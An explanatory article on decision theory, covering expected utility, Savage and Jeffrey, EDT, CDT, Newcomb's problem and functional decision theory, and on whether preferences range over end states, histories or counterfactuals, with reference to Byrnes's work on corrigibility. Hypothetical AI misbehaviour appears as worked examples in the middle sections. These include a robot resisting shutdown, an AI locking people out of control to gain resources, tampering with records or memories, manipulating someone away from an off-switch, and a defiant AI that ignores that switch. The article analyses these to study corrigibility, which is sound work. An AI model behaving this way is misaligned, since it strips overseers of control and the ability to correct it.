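# Logical decision theory and what an agent's preferences are about

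## Decisions, preferences and type signatures

An agent making a decision might be choosing among acts, among the later states of the world that those acts bring about, or among whole worlds. Writers disagree on the separate question of whether its preferences must be about the same kind of thing that it chooses.

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. In the best-known modern version, the agent chooses by considering what its acts cause. In a newer family, logical decision theory (LDT), it chooses as though it determines the output of its own decision algorithm. Some writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, infer from LDT that an ideal agent's preferences must be about whole worlds. Others, including the researcher Steven Byrnes, reply that a decision theory takes preferences as given and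 doesn't specify what they are about. Both sides use the idea of a type signature, which comes from computer programming.

### Type signatures

A type signature states what a function takes in and what it gives out. The University of Toronto's *Python Type Annotations*, a teaching page for the programming language Python, has a function for cube roots that opens with this line:

`def cube_root(x: int | float) -> float:`

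The part in brackets means that the input, x, may be a whole number (an "int") or a number with a decimal point (a "float"). The part after the arrow means that the output is a float. The line does not specify how to find the root, and a function that halved its input could have the same signature. It does rule out some inputs, such as the word "Tuesday", which is not a number. Mathematicians write f : X → Y for a function that takes members of the set X and returns members of the set Y. Haskell's notation for types closely follows this, as teaching notes from Dalhousie University point out.

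A utility function is a function in this sense. It takes in whatever the agent ranks and gives out a number, with higher numbers for the things the agent likes better:

U : X → ℝ

Here ℝ is the set of real numbers and X is the domain, the set of things the function assigns numbers to. The dispute over LDT and preferences is about X.

The type signature of U limits which preferences an agent can have. Suppose that X contains only the closing balances of a bank account. Then U must give the same number to a balance of $500 that the owner earned and a balance of $500 that the owner stole, because the input is the same. An agent with this utility function cannot object to theft as such. If X contains full histories of the account, U can give the two cases different numbers, but it does not have to. Two agents with the same domain can even want opposite things, so the signature does not determine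 which preferences an agent has.

### Preference, utility and expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) treats preference as a comparison in which an agent prefers A to B when it takes A to be more desirable or more choice-worthy. These comparisons form a ranking if they are complete and transitive. Completeness means that, of any two options, the agent finds at least one as good as the other. Transitivity means that if the agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then it finds C at least as good as A. If the set of options is also finite, some utility function represents the ranking, and the agent behaves as if it were maximizing that function.

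"Utility" is therefore a measure of preference. Bentham and Mill used the word for pleasure or happiness, but most decision theorists today do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* adds that the preferences need not be selfish. For example, a person may assign more utility to a gift to charity than to an expensive dinner.

Most choices involve uncertainty, and there a bare ranking is not enough. The usual rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

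EU(A) = Σ P(o if A) × U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o, and "P(o if A)" is the probability of the outcome if the agent performs act A.

The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but encumbered by the umbrella has utility 5, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. If she takes the umbrella, she is certain to be dry and encumbered, so the expected utility is 5. If she leaves it, the expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take the umbrella.

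If the three utilities change to 4, 2 and 8, the order of the outcomes stays the same, but taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving it becomes the better choice. The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities therefore matter, not just their order. The zero point and the unit don't matter, because adding the same amount to every utility, or multiplying each by the same positive number, never changes which act comes out best.

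### What the standard theories rank

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic account in 1944 of how to get the gaps between outcomes from preferences alone, which is to have the agent rank lotteries as well as outcomes. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a fixed probability for each. Suppose someone choosing a holiday prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can offer her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until she doesn't mind which she gets. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok is at 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

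Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this method works for any agent whose preferences over lotteries meet four conditions: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that if B is at least as good as A, it remains so when the agent mixes each in the same proportion with a third prospect. An agent whose preferences meet all four conditions acts as if it were maximizing expected utility. The theorem already involves two domains, since the agent ranks lotteries while the theorem's utility function u assigns numbers to outcomes. The value of a lottery follows from the values of its prizes.

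Lotteries come with their probabilities attached, and most real decisions do not. A mountaineer who wonders whether to try for a summit has to rely on her own beliefs about the weather. Leonard Savage's theory of 1954 covers such cases by starting from states and outcomes. States are features of the world that the agent is unsure of and cannot control; outcomes are what she cares about. An act is then a function from states to outcomes, f : S → O. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, uses Savage's example of a cook who is deciding whether to break a sixth egg into an omelette. Breaking it is the function that yields a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and a ruined omelette if it is rotten. Savage's agent ranks acts in this technical sense, by the formula

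U(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s))

where the sum runs over the states. If her ranking satisfies his axioms, it fixes both the probabilities she gives to states and, up to the choice of scale, the utilities she gives to outcomes.

Savage's theory requires an outcome to include everything that matters to the agent, although the word suggests only the condition of the world after the act. If lemonade is better on a hot day, for example, the outcome has to be "I drink lemonade in hot weather" rather than just "I drink lemonade". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an outcome can also include the fact that the agent told a lie, and can distinguish her lie from somebody else's. So an agent whose utility function has the signature u : O → ℝ need not care only about the future.

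Savage's theorem needs the agent to rank every possible function from states to outcomes. This includes acts that nobody could perform, such as one that yields "I drink lemonade in hot weather" in a state where the weather is cold. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* criticizes Savage's framework for requiring agents to rank clearly impossible acts, and prefers the alternative that Richard Jeffrey published in 1965.

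Jeffrey dropped the division into acts, states and outcomes. His agent ranks propositions, and a proposition is usually understood as a set of possible worlds: "it rains at noon" is the set of all worlds in which it rains at noon. Acts are propositions too, and the only thing special about them is that the agent has the power to make them true. The desirability of a proposition p is an average over the different ways p could be true:

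Des(p) = Σ P(pᵢ | p) × Des(pᵢ)

The pᵢ are mutually exclusive cases that together exhaust p, and P(pᵢ | p) is the probability of a case given p. With the walker's first set of utilities, "I leave the umbrella" divides into "I leave it and it rains", worth 0, and "I leave it and it stays dry", worth 10. If the chance of rain is 0.6 given that she leaves it, "I leave the umbrella" is worth 4.

That agrees with the earlier sum, but Savage's utilities ultimately depend on final outcomes, whereas Jeffrey's cases can themselves be uncertain prospects that divide further. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the theorem that supports Jeffrey's theory, and it assumes that every proposition can be split into finer ones. A single world cannot be split, so strictly speaking, an agent of this kind ranks only sets of worlds, never an individual world.

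Jeffrey's framework also has drawbacks. An agent's preferences may fit more than one set of probabilities, in which case we can't infer from them exactly what she believes. Her own acts are also propositions like any others, so she assesses them much as an onlooker would. Some philosophers, including Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, object that an agent should not assign probabilities to acts she is still deliberating about.

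### Evidential and causal decision theory

Expected utility is calculated using "the probability of the outcome if the agent performs the act", and there is much disagreement about what "if" means here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the problem with a coin of unknown bias. A toss that lands heads is evidence that the next toss will land heads, although the first toss has no influence on the second. An act can likewise be evidence for an outcome it does not cause, and the question is whether an agent should consider what her act indicates or only what it causes.

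Evidential decision theory (EDT) counts what the act indicates. It is the rule to choose the act that gives the highest expected utility when one conditions on performing it, and it is the natural reading of Jeffrey's formula. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper that argues for a version of LDT, sets the two side by side in matching notation:

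EDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(o(a, s))

CDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | do(a)) × u(o(a, s))

In both formulas, o(a, s) is the outcome that act a and state s jointly produce, and the sum runs over the states. P(s | a) is the conditional probability of the state given the act. The notation do(a) comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. To find P(s | do(a)), the agent imagines an intervention that sets her act to a, and revises her probabilities only for what is causally downstream of the act. *Causal decision theories*, a reference page for alignment researchers, describes the same procedure in physical terms. The agent imagines the universe as it is at the moment of action, changes only the physical act, and runs the laws of physics forward. Other versions of CDT don't use Pearl's notation. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who set out the contrast between the two theories in 1978,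 used the probability of the conditional "if I were to do a, then s would be the case".

In everyday cases the two rules agree. Studying raises a student's chance of passing the exam and is also good evidence that she will pass.

The two formulas use the same function u, with the same domain, and differ only in their probabilities. James Joyce generalized this point in 1999 with a single theorem that yields either theory, depending on how one interprets the probability in it. Jeffrey's choice of domain does not commit anyone to EDT either, since causal theorists such as Joyce have also worked with Jeffrey's propositions. At least for these two theories, then, what an agent ranks is a separate matter from how it should decide.

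### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb, led to the split between EDT and CDT. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already forecast her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that she would take that box alone. She knows all of this.

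| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **She takes one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **She takes both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

EDT recommends taking one box, because the predictor very likely foresaw the agent's choice. The opaque box very likely contains the million given that she takes one box, and is very likely empty given that she takes both. CDT recommends taking both, because the prediction has already been made and she cannot change what the box contains. Whatever is in it, taking both pays $1,000 more. The theories give opposite advice to an agent who simply wants more money, so they disagree about which probabilities to use.

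Defenders of one-boxing point out that people who take one box end up richer. Causal theorists answer that the problem rewards irrational behaviour. Some concede that a sensible person who expected the problem would train herself to take one box, but maintain that taking both is the rational act once the boxes are in front of her. The same structure arises without an uncanny predictor in medicine, when a condition and an attractive habit have a common cause, so that the habit is a sign of the condition but does not cause it.

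*Newcomb's Problem*, another reference page from the alignment community, says that most academics sided with CDT as of 2016, and that LDT proponents reject both that view and the framing of the problem as a contest between two theories.

### Why the domain matters in AI alignment

Many arguments about advanced AI start from an assumption about what the AI's preferences range over. In a stock example, a robot's only goal is that there be a cup of coffee on the table. If someone switches the robot off first, the coffee may never arrive, so the robot has a reason to prevent this, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. This argument assumes the robot cares only about a later state of the world. Suppose its preferences also cover how the coffee gets there, and it strongly disprefers any history in which it obstructs a person reaching for the switch. The robot still has some reason to stay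 on, but whether it resists depends on how it weighs the two concerns. If LDT did dictate the domain of an ideal agent's preferences, it would bear directly on which of these robots is a fair model of advanced AI.

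## What preferences can be about: end states, histories and actions

The robot that wants only coffee on the table has a utility function that assigns numbers to end states, while the robot that also cares how the coffee gets there has one with a different domain, histories. Two other domains come up in the debate about AI. One adds the agent's own actions to the history, and the other covers what would have happened in cases that never arose.

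### Four domains

Suppose that time passes in steps, numbered 1 to T, and that the world is in some state at each step. Call the set of possible states S. An end state is the condition of the world after a course of action is over, which in this simple model is the last state, s_T. A utility function over end states has the signature

U : S → ℝ

A traveller who wants only to be in Edinburgh by this evening has a preference of this kind. She is indifferent between the train, the coach and a lift from a friend, as long as they leave her equally rich and rested.

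A universe-history, or history for short, is everything that happens in a world from start to finish. In the model it is a sequence of states (s₁, s₂, …, s_T). If H is the set of all such sequences, a utility function over histories has the signature

U : H → ℝ

A traveller who wants to reach Edinburgh by the coastal line, for the sake of the view, has a preference over histories.

The third domain consists of sequences that also list what the agent does at each step, (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_T). A traveller who wants to drive herself there has a preference about her own actions. This is a separate domain only if the states leave out what the agent does. Many models in AI do leave it out, because they treat the agent as outside the world and sending actions into it. If the states include the agent's body, the history already shows that she is driving. One of Byrnes's critics has argued that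 preferences about actions therefore add nothing. An action that is a real event already belongs to the history of the world, and a preference about a bare label, such as "action 3", would lose its meaning if we swapped the labels around.

The fourth domain is counterfactual. A tenant wants a smoke alarm that would go off if there were a fire, and she wants this even in a year without fires. Let C be the set of circumstances that might arise, here "fire" and "no fire". A function f : C → H then gives the history that would follow in each circumstance, and the tenant's utility function takes in the whole of f:

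U : (C → H) → ℝ

The brackets show that the input is a function. The tenant's ranking depends on both f(fire) and f(no fire), although only one of those histories will happen.

AI researchers often use a narrower form of the third domain. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by giving it numerical rewards, the utility of a sequence is usually the sum of a reward for each step:

U(s₁, a₁, …, s_T) = Σ R(s_t, a_t)

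*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll et al., 2024) points out that sums like this cannot easily express preferences that extend over time, such as the wish to keep a promise. Suppose someone lends a neighbour a ladder on Friday. Whether this keeps a promise depends on what she said on Monday, but a reward that depends only on Friday's state and action is the same either way. A designer can get around this by including "ladder promised" in Friday's state, but only if they know in advance which past events will matter. A utility function over whole sequences doesn't need this workaround.

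### Rewriting one domain as another

We can rewrite any utility function over end states as one over histories. If u assigns numbers to end states, define

U(s₁, s₂, …, s_T) = u(s_T)

The new function depends only on a history's last state, so it ranks histories exactly as u ranks their last states. The traveller who only wants to be in Edinburgh assigns 1 to every history that ends with her there and 0 to the rest.

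Not every utility function over histories can be rewritten as one over end states. Suppose the traveller who likes the view gives 10 to the coastal journey and 6 to the inland one, and both journeys leave the world in the same state by evening. A function over end states must give both journeys the same number, as with the earned and stolen bank balances, so it cannot represent this preference. A utility function over histories therefore reduces to one over end states only if it gives the same number to any two histories with the same end state.

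Very few rankings meet this condition. A world with two possible states and three time steps has two end states and eight histories. If we allow ties, there are 3 ways to rank the end states and 545,835 ways to rank the histories. So only 3 of the rankings of histories depend on the end state alone.

The same reasoning applies to counterfactual preferences. We can turn a utility function over histories into one over functions from circumstances to histories by evaluating only the history that actually happens. We cannot always do the reverse, because someone can prefer a house with a working smoke alarm to one without, even if both houses have the same uneventful year.

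### Byrnes's preferences over future states

Byrnes's *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021) distinguishes preferences slightly differently. The post is about which preferences are compatible with corrigibility. A corrigible agent lets people shut it down or correct it and does not try to influence whether they do. Byrnes imagines an agent choosing between two courses of action. If it has a preference over future states, it decides by the state of the world after the course of action is finished, "or more centrally, long after". Any other preference can depend on anything, including what happens while the agent carries out the plan. Byrnes calls a preference purely consequentialist if it is only about future states.

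"There will be lots of paperclips" is a preference over future states. Byrnes contrasts this with "going to the football game", a concept that includes what a person does immediately and later, the setting, and what she expects to happen during the game and as a result of it. A ranking of how the world might be next month would leave most of that out. Byrnes says many human concepts are like this, including "the humans will remain in control". He thinks people have both kinds of preferences and that an AI could too.

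The post originally contrasted preferences over future states with "preferences over trajectories", where a trajectory is a history. Byrnes replaced the latter phrase with "other kinds of preferences" because it confused commenters. He had meant the original phrase as broadly as possible, so that it included, for example, a preference not to turn left at this moment. That preference can be expressed as a ranking of histories in which all those where the agent turns left now tie for last and all the others tie for first.

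One commenter had understood the phrase more narrowly. Preferences over trajectories are still about consequences in the physical world, this commenter objected, so they may be the purest form of consequentialism. On this view the broadest domain is the set of policies, where a policy is a rule that gives an action for every observation the agent might make. Some preferences over policies are plainly silly, such as the preference that one particular number inside a neural network be as high as possible. The commenter called a preference over policies consequentialist if it depends only on the histories that the policies lead to:

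u(π) = v(d(π))

Here π is a policy, d(π) is the history that results from it, and v is a utility function over histories. The preference not to turn left is consequentialist by this definition but not by Byrnes's. The word "trajectories" also made a poor contrast with "future states" because every preference over end states is also a preference over trajectories, as the rewriting above shows.

In a later exchange, a critic brought up an agent that wants diamonds in the stellar age, while stars still shine, and paperclips afterwards. Its utility depends on the world at two or more times, so a single end state does not determine it. Byrnes still counts this as a preference purely about future states. He replied that an agent may care about the world in both 3000 AD and 4000 AD, as long as the moments during its course of action play no big role in the decision. If the plan ends at step k, the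 utility function can depend on any or all of the states after step k.

The critic then asked why an agent that can care about many moments should be unable to care about the ones during the plan. To the critic, "the human remains in control" seemed to be a preference that the human be in control at every future time step. That is true if the future starts at the moment of decision, before the plan is carried out, but Byrnes counts from the end of the plan. Another reader pointed out that an agent that keeps acting may never reach that end, and that it is often unclear where one action stops and the next begins. The boundary is therefore vague for an agent that never finishes, but when a plan has a definite end, the boundary can change which plan the agent chooses.

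It is also unclear how much formal work has relied on pure preferences over future states. A commenter on *Consequentialism & corrigibility* noted that an earlier paper on corrigibility had assigned utilities to triples of an action, an observation and a second action, which are complete histories of a scenario with three time steps. The commenter suggested that preferences over future states might be a simplification from thought experiments, and Byrnes amended his post to acknowledge that the earlier paper's method did not use such preferences.

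### Continuous and eventual control

Suppose an AI has to choose between these two plans.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Resources at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan A** | People in control | People in control | People in control | 6 units |
| **Plan B** | People locked out | People locked out | People in control | 10 units |

The AI gives each unit of resources 1 point. If it also gives 5 points for people being in control at the end, plan A scores 6 + 5 = 11 and plan B scores 10 + 5 = 15, so the AI chooses plan B and locks people out. If it instead gives 5 points for every step at which people are in control, plan A scores 6 + 15 = 21 and plan B scores 10 + 5 = 15, so it chooses plan A and leaves them in control.

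Giving more weight to control at the end would not change which plan wins. If control is worth w points, plan A scores 6 + w and plan B scores 10 + w, so B wins by 4 whatever w is. When the AI counts every step, plan A scores 6 + 3w and plan B scores 10 + w, so A wins whenever w is greater than 2. Even then, the AI can choose a lockout that produces enough. At 5 points a step, plan B would win if it produced more than 16 units.

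This preference gives points for each step of control, so it can be expressed as a sum of rewards, the narrow form used in reinforcement learning. A single penalty for losing control, however long the loss lasts, is harder to express in this form, because the reward at step 2 would have to depend on whether people had already lost control at step 1.

*Consequentialism & corrigibility* makes the same contrast between "the humans will remain in control" and "the humans will ultimately wind up in control". An AI can satisfy the second by taking power away from people now and giving it back much later. In the discussion under a later post, *Foom and doom 2: Technical alignment is hard*, Byrnes wrote that if a superintelligent AI wants him to wind up with power, its best option might be to imprison him by force somewhere safe, gather as much power as it can, and then hand it over to him. This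 is plan B on a larger scale. The AI has no hostile aim, but it gives no weight to what happens to him in the meantime.

One might reply that people would remember being locked out, so the two plans would leave different end states, and an AI that cared only about end states could still take the difference into account. A commenter on *Consequentialism & corrigibility* argued more generally that the world is full of records, so an agent could care about the past by caring about what the records will contain. In the extreme case, a logbook records every event, and the agent has a preference about what the book will contain in the far future.

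Byrnes replied that if the agent can tamper with the logbook, it will, and in plan B it could lock people out and then alter their memories. If nobody can tamper with the logbook, Byrnes would rather say the agent has a preference over histories, and treat the logbook as a detail of how its designers built that preference in. The commenter doubted that anyone could change all the world's records consistently and in secret. That doubt seems right for human forgers, but it gives little assurance about a superintelligent AI.

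The objection becomes even more general if the laws of physics are reversible. The exact state of every particle at midnight on 1 January 2050 would then in principle determine everything that happened before, so no two histories would share an end state, and we could rewrite any utility function over histories as one over end states. Byrnes accepts this but considers it "kinda an irrelevant technicality", because a preference for telling the truth right now would become an unfathomably complicated preference about the arrangement of atoms in 2050. He therefore claims only that there may be no utility function over end states that anyone could realistically define and that would favour corrigible behaviour throughout.

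### Indexical and non-indexical preferences

The critic who brought up the diamonds was thinking of preferences about how the universe unfolds, not about what the agent itself does. Byrnes replied that whether a preference refers to the agent is separate from whether it is about future states. An indexical preference refers to the agent itself, as the word "I" refers to whoever is speaking. Two candidates who each want "that I win the election" have the same indexical preference but are rivals, while two voters who each want "that Ann wins the election" are on the same side.

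An indexical utility function needs one more input, which specifies who "I" is:

U : H × N → ℝ

Here N is the set of individuals in the world. The same history can then have a high utility when "I" refers to Ann and a low utility when "I" refers to her opponent. An indexical preference over end states uses S instead of H.

According to Byrnes, all four combinations are possible. These examples fill them in:

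| | Only about future states | Also about what happens along the way |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-indexical** | That there be many paperclips in 3000 AD | That people stay in control throughout |
| **Indexical** | That I own a house when I am sixty | That I do not lie |

Suppose a person can tell one lie to prevent five other people from lying. If she wants there to be as few lies as possible, she will tell it. If she wants not to lie herself, she will refuse, even though more lies will follow. Both preferences are about what happens along the way, and they differ only in that the second refers to her.

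An agent can sometimes satisfy an indexical preference by delegating. A commenter on *Foom and doom 2* suggested that a real non-consequentialist preference is like disgust at picking up insects, which someone may happily avoid by finding, or even building, another agent to do it. The commenter thought an aversion to murder was a misleading example, because people's wish to prevent suffering and death also supports it. An AI whose only scruple was "that I do not lock people out" might likewise get another machine to lock them out. The preference that people stay in control throughout counts against locking them out either directly or through another machine.

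### Counterfactual preferences

Being in control of an AI seems to include being able to switch it off, even if no one ever does. One commenter on *Consequentialism & corrigibility* argued that control is therefore a counterfactual matter. A history may or may not include someone switching the AI off, but people care about whether it would have gone off if they had wanted it to.

Byrnes first tried to capture this by ranking three histories. In the best, he does not press the off-switch. In the second, he presses it and the AI turns off, and in the worst, he presses it and the AI stays on. The commenter replied that none of these is a counterfactual, and that an AI with this ranking would have a reason to manipulate Byrnes, because it gets its best result by making sure he never presses the switch. In the commenter's view, the ranking requires only that the press and the shutdown coincide,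 whereas people want the press to cause the shutdown.

Two imaginary AIs make the difficulty plain. Nobody presses the switch of either one.

| | If someone presses the switch | If nobody presses it | What actually happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compliant AI** | It turns off | It stays on | Nobody presses, and it stays on |
| **Defiant AI** | It stays on | It stays on | Nobody presses, and it stays on |

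The outward events are the same in both cases, so a utility function over histories of outward events must assign both the same utility. A function with the signature U : (C → H) → ℝ, where C contains "someone presses" and "nobody presses", can assign the compliant AI a higher utility. Another commenter made the point in terms of policies, because corrigibility is partly about what an AI would do in several possible cases, and the actual history contains only one of them.

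Byrnes answered that a history, seen from a God's-eye view, includes both outward events and what goes on inside the AI, such as what the AI is trying to do. One could then rank a history low because the AI in it is set to resist, even if nobody ever tests it.

The commenter agreed that this would make an AI corrigible using only a ranking of histories, but saw a problem of self-reference. Suppose that in one of the highest-ranked histories the AI runs tit-for-tat, a strategy of copying the other player's last move. An AI that searches through possible strategies for the one with the best history will find tit-for-tat and follow it. But it is then running a search that arrived at tit-for-tat, which is a different program from tit-for-tat itself, so it brings about a different history from the one it was aiming for. The commenter also expected that real AI systems would not model themselves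 as just another part of the universe.

The two positions differ mainly in how much a history contains. If it contains only outward events, we can't tell from a single actual history whether the off-switch would have worked. If it also contains the AI's program, we could in principle find out by working through what the program would do in the case that did not arise. Some versions of LDT also assign utilities directly to programs and computations. Byrnes did not insist on histories, and told the commenter that the concept he had in mind for a corrigible AI would itself involve causality, counterfactuals and self-reference.

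## Choosing the output of a decision procedure

LDT treats an agent's choice as the output of a function that takes in the agent's beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. Other events can depend on the same function, such as a prediction made by working out what the agent will do. An agent who follows LDT compares the worlds in which the function gives different outputs, and chooses the output that goes with the best world.

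### From timeless to functional decision theory

The family began with timeless decision theory, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed online in 2009 and set out at length in 2010. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) on the forum LessWrong in 2009. In timeless decision theory, the agent updates its beliefs on what it has observed before choosing an output. In UDT, the agent skips the update and scores outputs or whole policies by its initial probabilities. Related ideas appear in a 2006 book by the computer scientist Gary Drescher and in work by the philosophers David Gauthier, Wolfgang Spohn and Christopher Meacham.

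*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the family a formula and compares it with the two standard theories. In this version, functional decision theory (FDT), the agent asks which output of her decision procedure would lead to the best outcome.

In their first example, a prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her twin reason in exactly the same way, and each must choose in a separate room whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. CDT recommends defecting, because this pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. FDT recommends cooperating, because the same reasoning produces both choices, so the agent gets $1,000,000 if she cooperates and only $1,000 if she defects.

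### Subjunctive dependence

Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the world each add 6288 and 1048. If you see 7336 on one display, you can be almost sure that the other shows 7336 too. Neither calculator affects the other, but both displays depend on the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares call this subjunctive dependence, which holds between two events that depend on the output of the same function even though neither causes the other.

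The displays would match even if people had built one calculator and aliens who had discovered arithmetic independently had built the other, so the match doesn't depend on the calculators' shared engineering history. The link can be imperfect, since a cosmic ray might disrupt one calculator and make its display an unreliable guide to the other's.

A coincidence does not count as dependence. The calculators in Paris and Tokyo may both be pink, but if the buyer in Paris had chosen a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. Yudkowsky and Soares count ordinary causation as a special case of dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies down the number on the display, what she writes also depends on the sum. FDT and CDT differ only where the dependence is not causal.

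In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) doubts that there is any fact about whether two physical processes compute the same function. He imagines a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of every positive answer and leaves it off every negative one. The calculator computes the negative of each sum if its users read the sign as we do, but it computes the same sums as ours if they use the sign to mean "positive". The machine is physically identical in both cases, so the function it computes seems to depend on how people read the sign.

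One commenter replied that we can translate each calculator's answers into the other's, and that an agent needs nothing more. If an agent takes one box and the predictor's simulation says "une boîte", the two still match. This seems right for a predictor, who has to interpret the simulation's answer before acting on it. But MacAskill also worries that, under some translation, the agent's algorithm would match many unrelated processes, perhaps including part of the US economy. FDT would then need a reason to ignore those translations.

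### The FDT formula

Yudkowsky and Soares write the rule as follows, with F here as shorthand for a longer expression of theirs:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(F = a))

The symbols have these meanings:

- P is the agent's probability function.
- G is a graph of what depends on what, including dependence on the outputs of functions.
- x is what the agent has observed.
- a is one of the acts available to her.
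- V is the utility of the outcome, and E(V | ...) is its expected value under the supposition that follows the bar.
- F is the variable in G that represents the output of FDT when it runs on P, G and x.
- argmaxₐ picks out the act for which the expected value is highest.

The expression do(F = a) denotes an intervention, as in Pearl's version of CDT, but on F and whatever depends on it in the graph. The agent scores each act this way and performs the one with the highest score.

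The formula refers to itself, because F represents what the agent is trying to work out. This is harmless, since she can have a variable for a quantity without knowing its value, just as a student can write "x" for the unknown in an equation. A harder problem is that the function can give only one output for a given input, so to compare outputs the agent has to suppose mathematical falsehoods, and it is disputed whether such suppositions make sense. There is also no established method for finding the graph, which Yudkowsky and Soares take as given.

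In this notation, the CDT formula becomes:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(A = a), x)

Here A is the agent's physical act. CDT intervenes on the act, whereas FDT intervenes on the output of the function that produces it. A CDT agent also conditions on her observation x, which is why x appears after the comma. In FDT, x instead determines which output the agent is choosing, because F is the function's output for the input x. The utility V is the same in both formulas.

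### Newcomb's problem

In a CDT agent's graph for Newcomb's problem, her predisposition points both to her act and to the prediction. When she intervenes on the act, she cuts the arrow that leads into it, so the prediction stays as it was. An FDT agent's graph has the function's output, F, in place of the predisposition:

F → act → payoff

F → prediction → opaque box → payoff

Intervening on F changes both her act and the prediction. No arrow runs from the act to the prediction, so she does not have to believe that she can affect the past.

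Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, and the sums are again $1,000,000 and $1,000. The CDT agent assigns some probability p to the opaque box being full and treats p as unaffected by her choice, so she values taking both boxes at $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box.

The EDT agent uses the probability that the box is full given her act. If she takes one box, this is 0.99, and the expected payoff is

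0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.

If she takes both, it is 0.01, and the expected payoff is

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

The FDT agent calculates the same two figures differently. Setting F to "one box" or "both" makes the prediction match F with probability 0.99.

| | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CDT** | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | Both |
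| **EDT** | $990,000 | $11,000 | One |
| **FDT** | $990,000 | $11,000 | One |

EDT recommends one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. FDT's recommendation also depends on how the predictor makes the prediction. MacAskill supposes that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and that the predictor looks only at nationality. The prediction may then be better than chance, but it does not depend on the agent's decision procedure, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks this undercuts the theory, because the intuition in favour of one box never seemed to depend on the predictor's method. Several commenters accepted FDT's recommendation and did not see it as a problem, since an English agent's choice does not affect their nationality.

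The method of prediction also matters to some causal theorists. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that a real predictor could use statistical patterns in people's histories to predict accurately enough for EDT to recommend taking one box. In such cases he defends taking both. But he thinks near-perfect prediction would require simulating the person's thoughts, and that the simulated person would be conscious and unable to tell that she was not the real one. CDT would then recommend one box, since her choice might be the one that causes the predictor to fill the opaque box. For example, if she thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real person, and cares about the real person's winnings in either case, taking one box gains an expected $500,000 and costs an expected $500. Neal reaches the same verdict as FDT here using only ordinary causation,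 but his argument, unlike FDT's, requires the simulation to be conscious.

### XOR blackmail

EDT and FDT agree in Newcomb's problem, so that case alone doesn't distinguish FDT from choosing whatever would be good news. *Cheating Death in Damascus* separates the two theories with a case called XOR blackmail. "XOR" is a term from logic for "exactly one of the two".

A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. She doesn't know whether the rumour is true. An honest predictor finds out, and also predicts whether she would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of these statements is true:

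1. The house has no termites, and she will pay.
2. The house has termites, and she will not pay.

The homeowner has just received the letter, which explains all this. If she follows EDT, she reasons that, given the letter, paying means the house has no termites and she loses only $1,000, while refusing means it has termites and she loses $1,000,000. She therefore pays, but her payment has no effect on whether the house has termites, which was settled before the predictor wrote to her.

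Now suppose she follows FDT, the chance of termites before the letter arrived was 10%, and the predictor makes no mistakes. F is the output of her decision function when she receives the letter. If F is "pay", the letter comes only when the house has no termites. She then loses $1,000,000 in 10% of cases and $1,000 in the other 90%, an average loss of $100,900. If F is "refuse", the letter comes only when the house has termites. She then loses $1,000,000 in 10% of cases and nothing in the rest, an average loss of $100,000. She refuses because the average loss is lower.

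In her graph, arrows run to the letter from F, through the prediction, and from the termites, but no arrow runs from F to the termites. F's output therefore helps determine whether she gets the letter, but does not change the probability that her house has termites. Once she has the letter, her act is evidence about the termites but does not affect them. EDT takes this evidence into account, while FDT does not. CDT, like FDT, recommends refusing, because paying costs $1,000 and has no effect on the house.

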